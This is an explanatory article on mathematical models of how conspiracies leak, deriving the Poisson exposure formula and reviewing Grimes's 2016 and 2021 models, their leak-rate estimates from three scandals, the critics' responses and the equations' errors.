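# Mathematical models of how conspiracies leak, and how their leak rates are estimated

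## What a leak model tries to estimate

A leak model calculates how likely a secret is to come out when N people know it for t years, and how long the secret can be expected to last. Besides N and t, it needs the small chance per year that a given person gives the secret away. The best-known example is in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which applied its model to claims such as a faked moon landing. The mathematics is much older and is not specific to secrets.

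People ask whether a conspiracy would leak because a stock argument against conspiracy theories is that if they were true, someone would have talked. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) finds this argument almost everywhere and considers it weak. He sees at least one much-cited version, the philosopher Brian Keeley's argument about the Oklahoma City bombing, as only personal incredulity presented as fact. A leak model tries to replace that incredulity with a numerical estimate of how likely a leak would be. Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research, took up the problem because believers in science-related conspiracies kept writing to him, according to the University of Oxford's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016).

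Governments would face the same question if they agreed to limit AI development and one suspected another of cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to catch a violator through its own staff: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. All three rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, treats whistleblowers as a source of information on covert training runs and as a deterrent to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible in under a year, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, some of them anonymous, for reporting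 secret AI projects. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and those are two of the three inputs of a leak model.

### The terms

A *person in the know* is someone who knows enough about a secret to reveal it, and N is the number of such people. N does not include a clerk on the payroll who orders supplies for a hidden laboratory without knowing its purpose.

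A *leak* is a disclosure by someone who knows the secret, whether deliberate, as in whistleblowing or defection, or accidental, as when someone leaves a document on a train. *Exposure* is the point at which the relevant audience accepts that the secret activity took place. That audience may be newspapers and voters for a domestic scandal, or a few dozen foreign officials for a broken treaty. A leak may not lead to exposure. Hagen points out that leaks and confessions do not reliably bring experts and mainstream news sources to agree that a conspiracy occurred.

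The *leak rate*, p, is the expected number of exposing leaks per person in the know per year, so a leak that convinces nobody does not count. Because p is a rate and not a probability, it has units, its value changes with them (10⁻⁵ per person per year is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per person per month), and it can exceed 1. The distinction makes little numerical difference for events as rare as leaks, but it matters for getting the formula right.

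The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a program that is still hidden will be exposed. In the simplest model, it equals N times p. A *person-year* is one person knowing the secret for one year.

### From one person to a formula

The model starts with one person who knows the secret and divides time into very short intervals of length δ. In each interval, the person makes an exposing leak with probability pδ. If p is 10⁻⁵ per year and the interval is a day, this probability is about 3 in 100 million. The probability that the person makes no exposing leak in the interval is therefore 1 − pδ.

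Now let N people know it, and assume that they act independently, so that one person's silence or disclosure has no bearing on anybody else's. The probability that all of them get through the interval is 1 − pδ multiplied by itself N times:

(1 − pδ)^N ≈ 1 − Npδ

The approximation drops the terms for two or more people leaking in the same interval. Those terms contain δ² or higher powers, so they become negligible compared with δ as the intervals get shorter. The group's hazard is therefore Np, the same as for one person who leaks at that rate.

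A span of t years contains t/δ intervals. If the chance is the same in each, and what happened in one has no effect on the next, the secret survives all of them with probability

(1 − Npδ)^(t/δ) → exp(−Npt) as δ → 0

The exponential comes from the logarithm. For small x, ln(1 − x) is very nearly −x, so the logarithm of the left-hand side is close to (t/δ) × (−Npδ), and δ cancels. What remains is −Npt. The probability of exposure within t years is whatever is left over:

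probability of exposure = 1 − exp(−Npt)

If 1,000 people share a secret for ten years and p = 10⁻⁵ (an illustrative value), the hazard is 1,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.01 per year. Over ten years, Npt = 0.1 and 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.095, so the secret has roughly a 10% chance of coming out. The length of the intervals hardly matters here. The secret's probability of surviving the decade is 0.9044 with one chance of exposure per year, and 0.9048 with one per month or in the continuous limit.

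A stream of events with these properties is a Poisson process. MIT OpenCourseWare's textbook chapter *Poisson Processes* gives several equivalent definitions, one of which matches the construction above. In that definition, the probability of one event in a short interval is proportional to the interval's length, two events almost never coincide, and event counts in separate intervals are independent, with the same rate throughout. Two colleagues who go to a reporter together violate these conditions. When the conditions hold, the number of exposing leaks in t years has a Poisson distribution with mean Npt. The probability of exactly k exposing leaks is (Npt)^k × exp(−Npt) / k!, and setting k to zero gives the survival formula again.

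The distribution also explains why the probability of exposure in the example is 9.5% and not 10%. The expected number of exposing leaks is 0.1, but this includes the roughly 0.5% chance of two or more, and any leak after the first adds to the expected number without changing whether the secret is exposed. Multiplying the three inputs therefore approximates the probability well only when Npt is small. At Npt = 1 the probability of exposure is 63%, and at Npt = 3 it is 95%.

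*A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units* uses the same expression for the chance that at least one patient passes a bacterium to another by time t. Epidemiologists also rearrange it to calculate a rate from a risk, and *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* gives both forms. For a secret, the rearranged formula is p = −ln(1 − L)/(Nt), where L is the probability of exposure by time t. Fitting a leak rate to a single real scandal this way is difficult because it requires a probability L for an event that happened only once.

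### What the formula takes for granted

The formula works even if some people are more discreet than others. When independent Poisson processes run side by side, their rates add (a proof is available on MIT OpenCourseWare), so the hazard is the sum of everyone's individual rates and p is the average of those rates. For example, if 990 people would never talk and ten each have a rate of 10⁻³ per year, the group's hazard is 0.01 per year, the same as for a thousand people at 10⁻⁵ each.

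The same addition rule covers discovery from outside. A leak model leaves out discovery by auditors, hackers, satellites and rival intelligence services. If outside discovery occurs at a steady rate h, independently of the insiders' actions, the total hazard is Np + h, so the leak model gives a lower bound on the chance of exposure.

The model can also account for failed leaks. Suppose people who know the secret disclose something at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, and one disclosure in ten convinces the relevant audience. If each disclosure succeeds or fails independently of the others, the successful ones also form a Poisson process, with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year. So p depends on both how readily people talk and how readily others believe them. A government can lower p by discrediting defectors as well as by hiring more loyal staff.

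The constant-rate model assumes that every person leaks independently at the same unchanging rate, so the chance of future exposure doesn't depend on how long the secret has already lasted. If the 1,000 people in the example have kept quiet for ten years, the chance of exposure in the next ten is still 9.5%. The true chance could be higher or lower. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates both possibilities with a bus. If the bus comes every 16 minutes without fail, a passenger who has waited 15 minutes will be on board within a minute, but if it often breaks down, a 15-minute wait is a sign that the rest of the wait will be long. A secret that has held for a decade could resemble the unreliable bus, because its survival is some evidence that the people who know it are unusually discreet, and the model doesn't take that evidence into account.

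### Trading people for time

The formula depends on N, p and t only through their product, so for a fixed leak rate, only the number of people multiplied by the number of years matters. This makes the person-year a convenient unit. It comes from epidemiology, where a rate is the number of new cases divided by the total time that the people under observation spent at risk, as Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* explains. Martin's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* gives the example of 100 people for one year, 50 people for two years and 200 people for six months, each of which makes 100 person-years. If people join and leave a secret program, the total is the sum of the time that each of them knew the secret.

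Doubling the headcount therefore has the same effect as doubling the time. With p still at 10⁻⁵:

| People in the know | Years | Person-years | Expected exposing leaks | Probability of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
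| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 3 | 95.0% |

People and years are interchangeable only while the rate is constant. Martin gives the example that two deaths among two people over 50 years produce the same rate as two deaths among 100 people in one year, though few readers would consider these the same finding. He adds that rates calculated over long periods may mean less, and that rates are seldom calculated over periods of around 20 years. Many of the secrets that interest conspiracy theorists are older than that. Increasing the number of people from 1,000 to 2,000 doubles the hazard only if the added people are on average as likely to talk as the first 1,000. If they are all career intelligence officers, they may add very little to it.

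Because the hazard is the product Np, the time a secret came out can be used to estimate Np, but not N or p separately. Someone who counts ten times too many people will infer a leak rate ten times too low. These errors cancel within that one program, but not when the leak rate is applied to another program whose people were counted differently.

The average time to exposure is 1 divided by the hazard, which gives 100 years in the example (1/0.01). The median is shorter, about 69 years (ln 2 divided by the hazard), because a few very long-lived secrets raise the average.

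These figures help determine how much anyone can conclude from silence, which is usually the only evidence an outsider has. Suppose a theory requires 1,000 people to know the secret, and ten years have passed without exposure. If the theory were true, there would still be a 90% chance of hearing nothing, so the silence is barely evidence against it. With 30,000 people, that chance falls to 5%, and the argument that someone would have talked starts to become convincing. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a rival has kept to a treaty can take reassurance from silence only to the extent that a violation would probably have come out by now.

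The probability of exposure then depends heavily on the leak rate p. In the example of 1,000 people and ten years, it is 63% if the true rate is 10⁻⁴ and 1% if the rate is 10⁻⁶. The estimate can go wrong in four ways: the formula may contain a mistake, the count of people may include many who knew nothing, the leak rate may not be constant, and the data may be too few or too unrepresentative to determine that rate.

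## The 2016 model of conspiracy viability

Grimes estimated the leak rate at about 4 in a million per person per year. He reached his conclusions about faked moon landings and hidden cancer cures by putting that rate and the number of people each plot would need into a formula close to the one derived above.

He wanted a way to judge whether a given conspiracy could last and how large it would have to be. He did not rule conspiracies out from the start because some allegations turn out to be true, and he cites Watergate and government spying on internet users. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the conspiracy exists and works out how long it would stay secret. He targeted beliefs about science that he considers harmful, such as the claim that doctors are hiding the dangers of vaccines. He did not expect to persuade committed believers, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's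 *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?*, he hoped to reach undecided people who wonder whether scientists could keep up a hoax.

### Assumptions and equations

Grimes assumes that conspirators are generally dedicated to keeping the secret, and that a single leak from any of them, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the conspiracy. His p therefore depends only on how readily conspirators leak. The model probably overstates how fragile a secret is by assuming that any leak exposes it, but it also omits the risk that outsiders will discover the secret themselves.

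Leaks are then rare and independent events, which Grimes models as a Poisson process. The probability that the conspiracy has failed by time t is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

where φ is the expected number of failures per year. He calculates φ from the number of conspirators:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

φ is the chance that at least one of N people exposes the secret in a year, where p is each person's chance of doing so. With Grimes's value of p and 1,000 people, φ is 0.00408 per year, and the simpler product Np is 0.00409. For hundreds of thousands of people, the two differ greatly because Np keeps growing with N, while φ cannot exceed 1.

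The number of people in the know may change over time, so Grimes offers three forms for N(t), with N₀ as the number at the start. The simplest is a constant:

N(t) = N₀

The constant form applies to a deception that needs upkeep, in which new people have to replace those who leave. A climate hoax would be an example, since somebody would have to falsify each year's temperatures. Grimes uses this form for nearly all his results.

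A one-off event needs no recruits afterwards, and the people who took part in it gradually die. For this case he uses a Gompertz curve, a description of human mortality in which the risk of death rises exponentially with age:

N(t) = N₀ exp[(α/β)(1 − e^(β(t + tₑ)))]

The average age of the conspirators at the time of the event is tₑ. Grimes sets α to 10⁻⁴ and β to 0.085. With these values, a 40-year-old has a 0.3% risk of dying within the year, and this risk doubles about every eight years. Roughly a third of a group aged 40 at the event would still be alive 40 years later.

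The last form is for conspirators who disappear faster than that, through infighting or because someone is killing them:

N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / t₂

In one version of the model, conspirators are murdered over time, and half of them are dead after t₂ years. Grimes thinks this is unrealistic, because the killings would be a second conspiracy to hide and the survivors would panic. He also considers the case where each survivor's leak rate grows as e^(λt). The plotters then gain almost nothing from the murders, because the number of people falls as fast as the leak rate rises and the product of the two stays constant.

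The published graphs for both kinds of shrinking group wrongly showed the probability of exposure rising to a peak and then falling. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this error five weeks later.

### Three scandals and a leak rate

To find p, Grimes needed real conspiracies with a known duration and at least a rough headcount. He chose three American ones.

PRISM was a National Security Agency (NSA) program for spying on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 and kept withholding penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun made the study public in 1972. The third case is the FBI's forensic laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unscientific methods before going public in 1998.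 A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

| Case | People | Years | Person-years | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Getting from the headcounts and durations to p also takes a value for L, the probability of exposure by the time each secret came out. Grimes assumes that it had reached at least one half in each case. Setting L to exactly one half gives φ = ln 2 / t, and solving for p gives

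p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, φ is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116, which corresponds to an 11.6% chance of exposure in any one year. With 30,000 people, this gives a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. If the true probability of exposure within the six years was above one half, the true p was higher, so Grimes treats his values as lower bounds.

The estimates of p are lower bounds only if each secret's probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out. In a constant-rate model, half of all secrets come out before that point, and for those the formula gives a p that is too high. The formula also sets p at roughly 0.7 divided by the person-years, so any two cases with similar person-years will give similar leak rates, whatever the people involved were like. The close match between PRISM and Tuskegee therefore does not show that the two cases independently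 measured the same human tendency.

Grimes calls his estimate of p a best case for the conspirators, because he resolved nearly every uncertainty in the direction that lowers p. He counted the NSA's entire staff, though he says far fewer probably knew about PRISM. He could not find historical staff numbers for Tuskegee, so he used the present-day officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although the study mainly involved its much smaller venereal disease division. For the FBI, he used the modern forensic staff. He also used the longest duration he considered realistic, such as six years for PRISM, which was reported to have lasted five or six.

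The exception is the FBI case, where "realistic" made a large difference. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would give 66 years and a leak rate of 2.11 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth of the value in the table. Grimes instead counted from 1992, when Whitehurst's letters began, because the early examiners are unlikely to have known that their methods were flawed. The FBI figure did not affect his main results, which used the lowest of the three values, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, 60 times smaller than the FBI figure.

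Critics have disputed the headcounts and durations, and the leak rate is estimated from only three cases. Grimes notes that using exposed conspiracies may overestimate the rate because well-kept ones are missing. He thinks his other choices more than offset this, and points out that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly.

### How long the plots would last

For each of four popular conspiracy theories, Grimes counted the people who would have to be involved and calculated when the probability of exposure would pass 95%.

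The 2016 model's estimate for the moon landing uses NASA's peak employment of 411,000, in 1965. The chance that none of these people leaks in a given year is (1 − 4.09 × 10⁻⁶)^411,000, or about 0.186, so φ is 0.814. L reaches 95% when tφ equals ln 20, or about 3.0, which gives t = 3.0 / 0.814 = 3.68 years. Treating the hoax as a single event whose participants gradually die gives the same answer to two decimal places, because very few of them would die of old age in under four years.

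| Supposed conspiracy | People counted | N | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked moon landing | NASA staff in 1965 | 411,000 | 3.68 |
| Climate change hoax | Published climate scientists | 29,083 | 26.77 |
| Climate change hoax | Climate scientists, NASA staff and members of four scientific societies | 405,000 | 3.70 |
| Vaccine cover-up | Staff of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control | 22,000 | 34.78 |
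| Vaccine cover-up | The same, plus eight drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | Staff of eight drug companies | 714,000 | 3.17 |

The results depend heavily on whom Grimes counts as a conspirator. A vaccine cover-up confined to two health agencies could last a generation before exposure became nearly certain. That time falls to about three years only if everyone at Pfizer, Novartis and six other companies is involved. Grimes defends the wide counts by arguing that anyone who works with the data would have to know about the fraud, since other scientists would otherwise find it when they examined the results. This argument is plausible for climate researchers, but it less clearly applies to a drug company's sales staff. Grimes describes the headcounts as order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

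He also calculated how many people could share a secret for a given time with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The limit is 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten, 628 for 20, 251 for 50 and 125 for a century. (The paper also gives 2,531 for five years, but the formula yields 2,521.) Each limit multiplied by its number of years is roughly 12,500, so at this leak rate a conspiracy's risk of exposure passes 5% after about 12,500 person-years.

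The allowance is only as accurate as the estimate of p. If the FBI value is right, the allowance falls to about 210 person-years, enough for 42 people to keep a secret for five years or two people for a century. Grimes acknowledges that p probably varies a lot between conspiracies, depending on how much the members have invested. He thinks lasting conspiracies stay secret more because they are small than because their members are unusually discreet. For later work, he suggests agent-based models, which simulate interactions between individual conspirators with their own motives.

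### Reception

The press liked the paper but tended to omit the 95% threshold. The University of Oxford announced that a moon-landing hoax would have been exposed in three years and eight months. In the model, that is when the chance of exposure reaches 95%, and it passes one half after only ten months. For a vaccine conspiracy, the university gave three years and two months but left out the 35-year result for a conspiracy limited to the two health agencies. The Week's headline was *The maths equation threatening to disprove conspiracy theories*. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* presented the headcount limits as tips for plotters, though it called the exercise a thought experiment. Grist warned that the inputs from the three scandals were estimates.

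Some of the harshest responses came from fellow sceptics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected to the data and found a calculus error. He also reported that a speaker on *Thought for the Day*, a religious slot on BBC radio, had cited the paper as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, arguing that so many witnesses could not have kept up a lie for two thousand years. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* told readers who had shared the news on Facebook to delete their posts. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the study interesting in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, but ten days later he added a link to an essay that he said debunked it.

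### The COVID-19 version

Five years later, Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied a revised model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax, a pretext for mass vaccination or a result of 5G radio signals. The new general formula is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ Φ(s) ds), where Φ(s) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(s)

The integral adds up the hazard week by week, so the formula also works when the number of people changes. If N is constant, it reduces to the 2016 equation.

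In 2016 Grimes had considered groups that stay the same size or shrink. A COVID-19 conspiracy would have had to grow, because more and more scientists were studying the virus and each of them would have had to join in. He estimated this growth from the weekly count of published papers on COVID-19, assuming three new complicit authors per paper, and fitted a power law to it:

N(t) = N₀ + 383 × t^1.714

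Here t is in weeks and N₀ is the fixed number of other conspirators, such as health agency staff. The second term is about 20,000 researchers after ten weeks and 313,000 after fifty. He set p to his earlier best-case rate, converted to 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ per week.

| Conspirators | N₀ | Weeks to 50% | Weeks to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health bodies | 52,765 | 171 | 740 |
| Public health bodies and researchers | 52,765 | 50 | 97 |
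| Drug companies | 886,640 | 11 | 45 |
| Telecoms companies | 2,125,673 | 5 | 20 |
| All of these | 3,065,078 | 4 | 14 |

Including the researchers makes a large difference to the second row. After 50 weeks, the health agencies' staff have contributed about 2.6 million person-weeks and the researchers about 5.8 million. Multiplying the total by p gives an expected 0.65 exposing leaks, or a 48% chance of exposure, close to the 50% that Grimes reports.

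The case against a hoax is weak if the researchers are left out. When the paper appeared in March 2021, about 60 weeks after scientists published the genome of the virus, a conspiracy limited to the health agencies would have had only about a 22% chance of being exposed. Grimes's argument therefore depends on including the wider groups. He rejects the objection that a well-run plot would tell only a few people in each organization, arguing that this cannot work in science because independent researchers check each other's claims. For instance, a small team that had engineered the virus would have needed everyone who later studied the genome to keep quiet about signs of tampering.

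He also varied p by a factor of 100 and the number of conspirators from 25,000 to a million. A conspiracy lasted for an appreciable time only when both were low.

The 2016 and 2021 papers give very different exposure times for a drug-company conspiracy, even though their leak rates are almost the same (7.69 × 10⁻⁸ per week is 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year). In the 2016 paper, a plot among 714,000 employees reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 3.17 years, or 165 weeks. In the 2021 paper, a plot among 886,640 reaches it in 45 weeks. The time is nearly four times shorter with only a quarter more people, and most of the difference comes from the switch from years to weeks. Because φ cannot exceed 1 per unit of time, the 2016 calculation allowed at most one expected failure per year, while the 2021 calculation allowed up to 52.

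## Two mathematical faults in the 2016 model

Grimes's equations contained two errors. The first made the chance that a secret had come out fall over time if the number of conspirators was shrinking. Grimes fixed this in March 2016. The second, which the correction left in place, limits every conspiracy, however large, to one expected exposure per year. This distorts the results for very large conspiracies and for secrets that last only months.

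### Exposure curves that fell

Grimes's paper came out on 26 January 2016. Three days later Jonathan Jones, under the username nmrqip, posted the comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) on the journal's website. He objected that Grimes had put a changing quantity into a formula that works only for a constant one.

In L = 1 − exp(−tφ), the product tφ is meant to be the expected number of exposures so far, and it is correct if φ has been constant. If the group is shrinking, φ was higher in the past, so multiplying the latest φ by the whole elapsed time leaves out much of the early risk. Robbins checked the model with a simple computer simulation and found that each point on Grimes's curves gives the chance of exposure for a group that had always been its current size.

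In one of Grimes's examples, a group of 5,000 conspirators halves every ten years and has a leak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. After 30 years, 625 people are left. The original formula multiplies 625 by 30 to get 18,750 person-years, but the group has accumulated about 63,000, more than half of them in the first decade.

| Years since the event | People left | Chance of exposure, original formula | Chance of exposure, corrected formula |
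|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 14 | 1,895 | 12.4% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 1,250 | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 30 | 625 | 8.9% | 26.9% |
| 50 | 156 | 3.8% | 29.3% |

The original curve for the chance that the secret has come out peaks at 12% after 14 years and then declines. That is impossible, because the chance that it comes out within 50 years includes the chance that it comes out within 14. Jones compared the falling curves to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life if you wait long enough. He later added that the curves imply negative probabilities.

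The corrected formula adds up the hazard over time. The expected number of exposing leaks is then very nearly p times the person-years accumulated so far, and for a group that halves every t₂ years, those are

∫₀ᵗ N(s) ds = N₀ × (t₂ / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/t₂))

The last bracket approaches 1 as time passes, so this group never accumulates more than 5,000 × 10 / 0.693, or about 72,000 person-years. Over that total, the expected number of exposing leaks is 0.36, which gives a 30% chance that the secret ever comes out. The corrected curve levels off at 30% because in the other 70% of cases everyone who knew the secret has gone without giving it away.

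The error was larger in the case where conspirators die naturally. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, Grimes originally calculated that the chance of exposure peaked at 38% after 29 years. When the hazard is added up correctly, the chance keeps rising and levels off at about 56%.

### The dispute over what the error meant

Grimes replied to Jones within an hour and a half. He agreed that a changing φ needs a different kind of Poisson process and noted that his version understated the risk for shrinking groups. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor at *PLOS ONE*, also agreed. He expected the conclusions to stand, because the corrected curves would be higher than the published ones, but he said someone should check. An update to Mother Jones' *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb* (2016), an article that had relied on the paper, quotes Bauch as saying he did not foresee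 a retraction.

The error was large but did not change the paper's conclusions. Robbins took this to mean that Grimes had never tried the shrinking-group equations on a case long enough for deaths to matter. He compared this to Newton proposing that all objects fall to the ground within two seconds, after testing the law only from heights of up to a metre. Robbins argued that without those equations, the paper was a standard probability curve with an unsupported leak rate plugged in.

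Richard Tol, another commenter, thought the equations would not have been new even if they had been correct, because the statistician David Cox had published survival models with time-varying probabilities in 1972. Jones asked how the paper had passed peer review. Grimes had plotted the falling curves in two figures and discussed what they meant.

Bauch answered on 4 February that research often applies old mathematics to a new subject, and that he knew of nobody who had applied a Poisson process to conspiracies before. He wrote that demanding a citation to Poisson was like demanding one to Leibniz for every integral. Tol accepted that the citations were a matter of politeness. But he replied that if the mathematics was textbook material, the paper's contribution had to be its data, which he considered too thin to support any conclusion. He also thought that promoting such a minor contribution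 in the popular media had been a mistake.

Bauch was right that this error barely affects the published failure times. Only one of them, for the moon landing as a one-off event, used a shrinking group, and that group barely shrinks in under four years. The error makes the analysis conservative only for shrinking groups, although Bauch wrote that it necessarily does so. In a growing group the latest φ is the highest so far, so the error exaggerates the risk. For the COVID-19 scenario in which ever more researchers join the health agencies, the original formula would have put the chance of exposure after 50 weeks at 75%, while the corrected one, which Grimes used in that paper, gives 48%.

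### The March correction

The correction appeared on 1 March 2016 and replaced the product tφ with the integral of φ over time, the form that the 2021 paper also uses. Grimes also redrew the two faulty graphs and told readers to disregard his equation for when the chance of exposure peaks, since that chance no longer has a peak. He wrote that the conclusions were unchanged because he had calculated them for a constant number of conspirators.

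One corrected figure is confusing because it makes the secret look safer, even though the corrected curves are higher than the old ones. For a one-off event whose participants have an average age of 40, the chance of exposure passes 5% at around 650 participants in the original paper and at 1,328 in the correction.

The two numbers cover different periods. A conspiracy of 1,328 people has a 5% chance of exposure within ten years, whereas one of 650 had a 5% chance at the peak of the original curve, almost three decades after the event. The original formula would have allowed about 1,364 people for ten years, so the correction lowers that limit slightly. If the secret has to last until everyone who knows it has died, the correction lowers the limit from about 650 people to about 380.

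### A yearly probability used as a rate

The correction kept the formula φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives a yearly probability. The exponent should contain a rate instead, which can be greater than 1.

The chance that all N people keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that they keep quiet for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt) = exp(tN ln(1 − p)). The correct rate is therefore −N ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly Np when p is a few in a million.

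With 411,000 NASA employees and Grimes's leak rate, φ is 0.814, so the chance of exposure in the first year should be 81%. But Grimes's formula with φ = 0.814 and t = 1 gives 1 − exp(−0.814), or 56%. Replacing φ with the hazard Np, which is 1.68, gives 1 − exp(−1.68), or the correct 81%.

Because φ can't exceed 1, the chance of exposure by time t can't exceed 1 − exp(−t), no matter how many people know. That limit takes ln 20 years, almost exactly three, to reach 95%. The largest conspiracies in the paper all fail after three to four years mostly because of this ceiling on φ. The Christian Science Monitor reported that range as the expected lifetime of all four conspiracies. With Np as the hazard instead of φ, the moon-landing hoax reaches a 95% chance of exposure after 1.78 years rather than 3.68.

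The ceiling also makes the answer depend on the unit of time, which it should not. For the 714,000 drug-company employees in the supposed cancer-cure plot, Grimes's formula gives 3.17 years when p is a yearly figure. Converting the same leak rate to a monthly figure gives 1.16 years, a weekly figure 1.05 years, and a daily figure 1.03 years. The ceiling matters much less in the 2021 paper, which works in weeks.

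The Dutch website Kloptdatwel caught this error in early 2016. A note added to its post on the paper says that the exponent should contain the number of conspirators multiplied by each person's leak rate. It adds that the difference hardly matters for the three scandals Grimes used to estimate p, but that with hundreds of thousands of conspirators the correct formula predicts much earlier leaks. A reader commented that Grimes's formula implies a minimum time to exposure however large N is. The reader put this at about four months for a 50% chance, although the formula gives ln 2 years, or just over eight months. Another comment points out that the March correction repeats the mistake.

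The number of people at which the ceiling starts to matter depends on the leak rate. At Grimes's preferred rate, φ is 1% below Np for about 5,000 people and 10% below it for about 52,000. At the rate he derived from the FBI case, which is 60 times higher, the gap reaches 10% with fewer than 900 people.

### Secrets that last only months

Because of the ceiling, the chance of exposure can't exceed 22% within three months or 39%, which is 1 − exp(−0.5), within six months. Even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, Grimes's yearly formula would give it a 61% chance of lasting half a year. For the 411,000 people at NASA, the formula gives a 33% chance of exposure within six months, while the hazard Np gives 57%.

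The other consequence is that Grimes's method cannot estimate p from a scandal exposed in less than about eight months. The method assumes a 50% chance of exposure by the time t when the secret came out, so φ = ln 2 / t. If t is less than ln 2 years (0.69 years), φ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for any leak rate. For a secret that came out after six months, φ would be 1.39, and solving for p would require the Nth root of 1 − 1.39, or −0.39, which gives no valid probability.

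Such a case is possible. If 200 people keep a secret for six months before it comes out, that is 100 person-years. With the hazard Np and the same assumed 50% chance, p = ln 2 / (Nt) = 0.693 / 100, or about 0.007 per person per year.

For secrets that last a little longer than eight months, the rule has a solution, but its estimate of p is much too high. It is 4.7 times too high for a secret that came out after 0.7 years and 70% too high after one year. The error shrinks to 6% at six years and 1.4% at 25 years, so it had little effect on the three cases Grimes chose. Adding short-lived programs to the data would require using the hazard Np.

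### What survives the repairs

A full repair uses Np both to estimate the leak rate and to predict how long a secret lasts. The estimate from PRISM, which Grimes used for his main results, then falls from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. The Tuskegee estimate falls from 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.14 × 10⁻⁶, and the FBI estimate from 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.31 × 10⁻⁴. With these lower rates, the model predicts that secrets last slightly longer, which partly offsets the effect of removing the ceiling.

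| Supposed conspiracy | N | Years to 95%, as published | Years to 95%, hazard Np | Years to 95%, hazard Np and new leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 411,000 | 3.68 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| Climate, published scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 | 25.19 | 26.75 |
| Climate, with scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| Vaccines, health agencies only | 22,000 | 34.78 | 33.29 | 35.36 |
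| Vaccines, with drug companies | 736,000 | 3.15 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.17 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The results for the two smaller groups hardly change. With Grimes's own inputs, the four largest conspiracies would be exposed in a third to a half of the published time, which strengthens his case against them. Mother Jones had calculated that a climate hoax dating from the climatologist James Hansen's 1988 testimony to Congress would have been exposed by 1992 if the scientific bodies were involved. The repaired model gives 1990. The maximum number of people who can share a secret with a 5% risk of exposure rises by about 6%, for example from 2,521 to 2,664 for a secret kept five years.

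The total risk that a one-off conspiracy has been exposed since the event never goes down, contrary to the claim that it eventually falls. Only the risk in each year falls, as the conspirators die.

Grimes also wrote in the abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", a claim that was doubtful even before the repairs. At the new leak rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take 180 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure and 13 years to reach 5%, the threshold Grimes used for his limits on the number of conspirators. The equations support the weaker claim that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure, all else being equal, which even Hagen accepts.

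## Who counts as knowing the secret, and what counts as exposure

Correcting the equations does not change their inputs. For PRISM, Grimes set N, the number of people who knew the secret, to 30,000 because the NSA had about that many staff. He also assumed that a single leak from any of them would expose the program. The estimated leak rate depends on both choices, and philosophers have criticized both.

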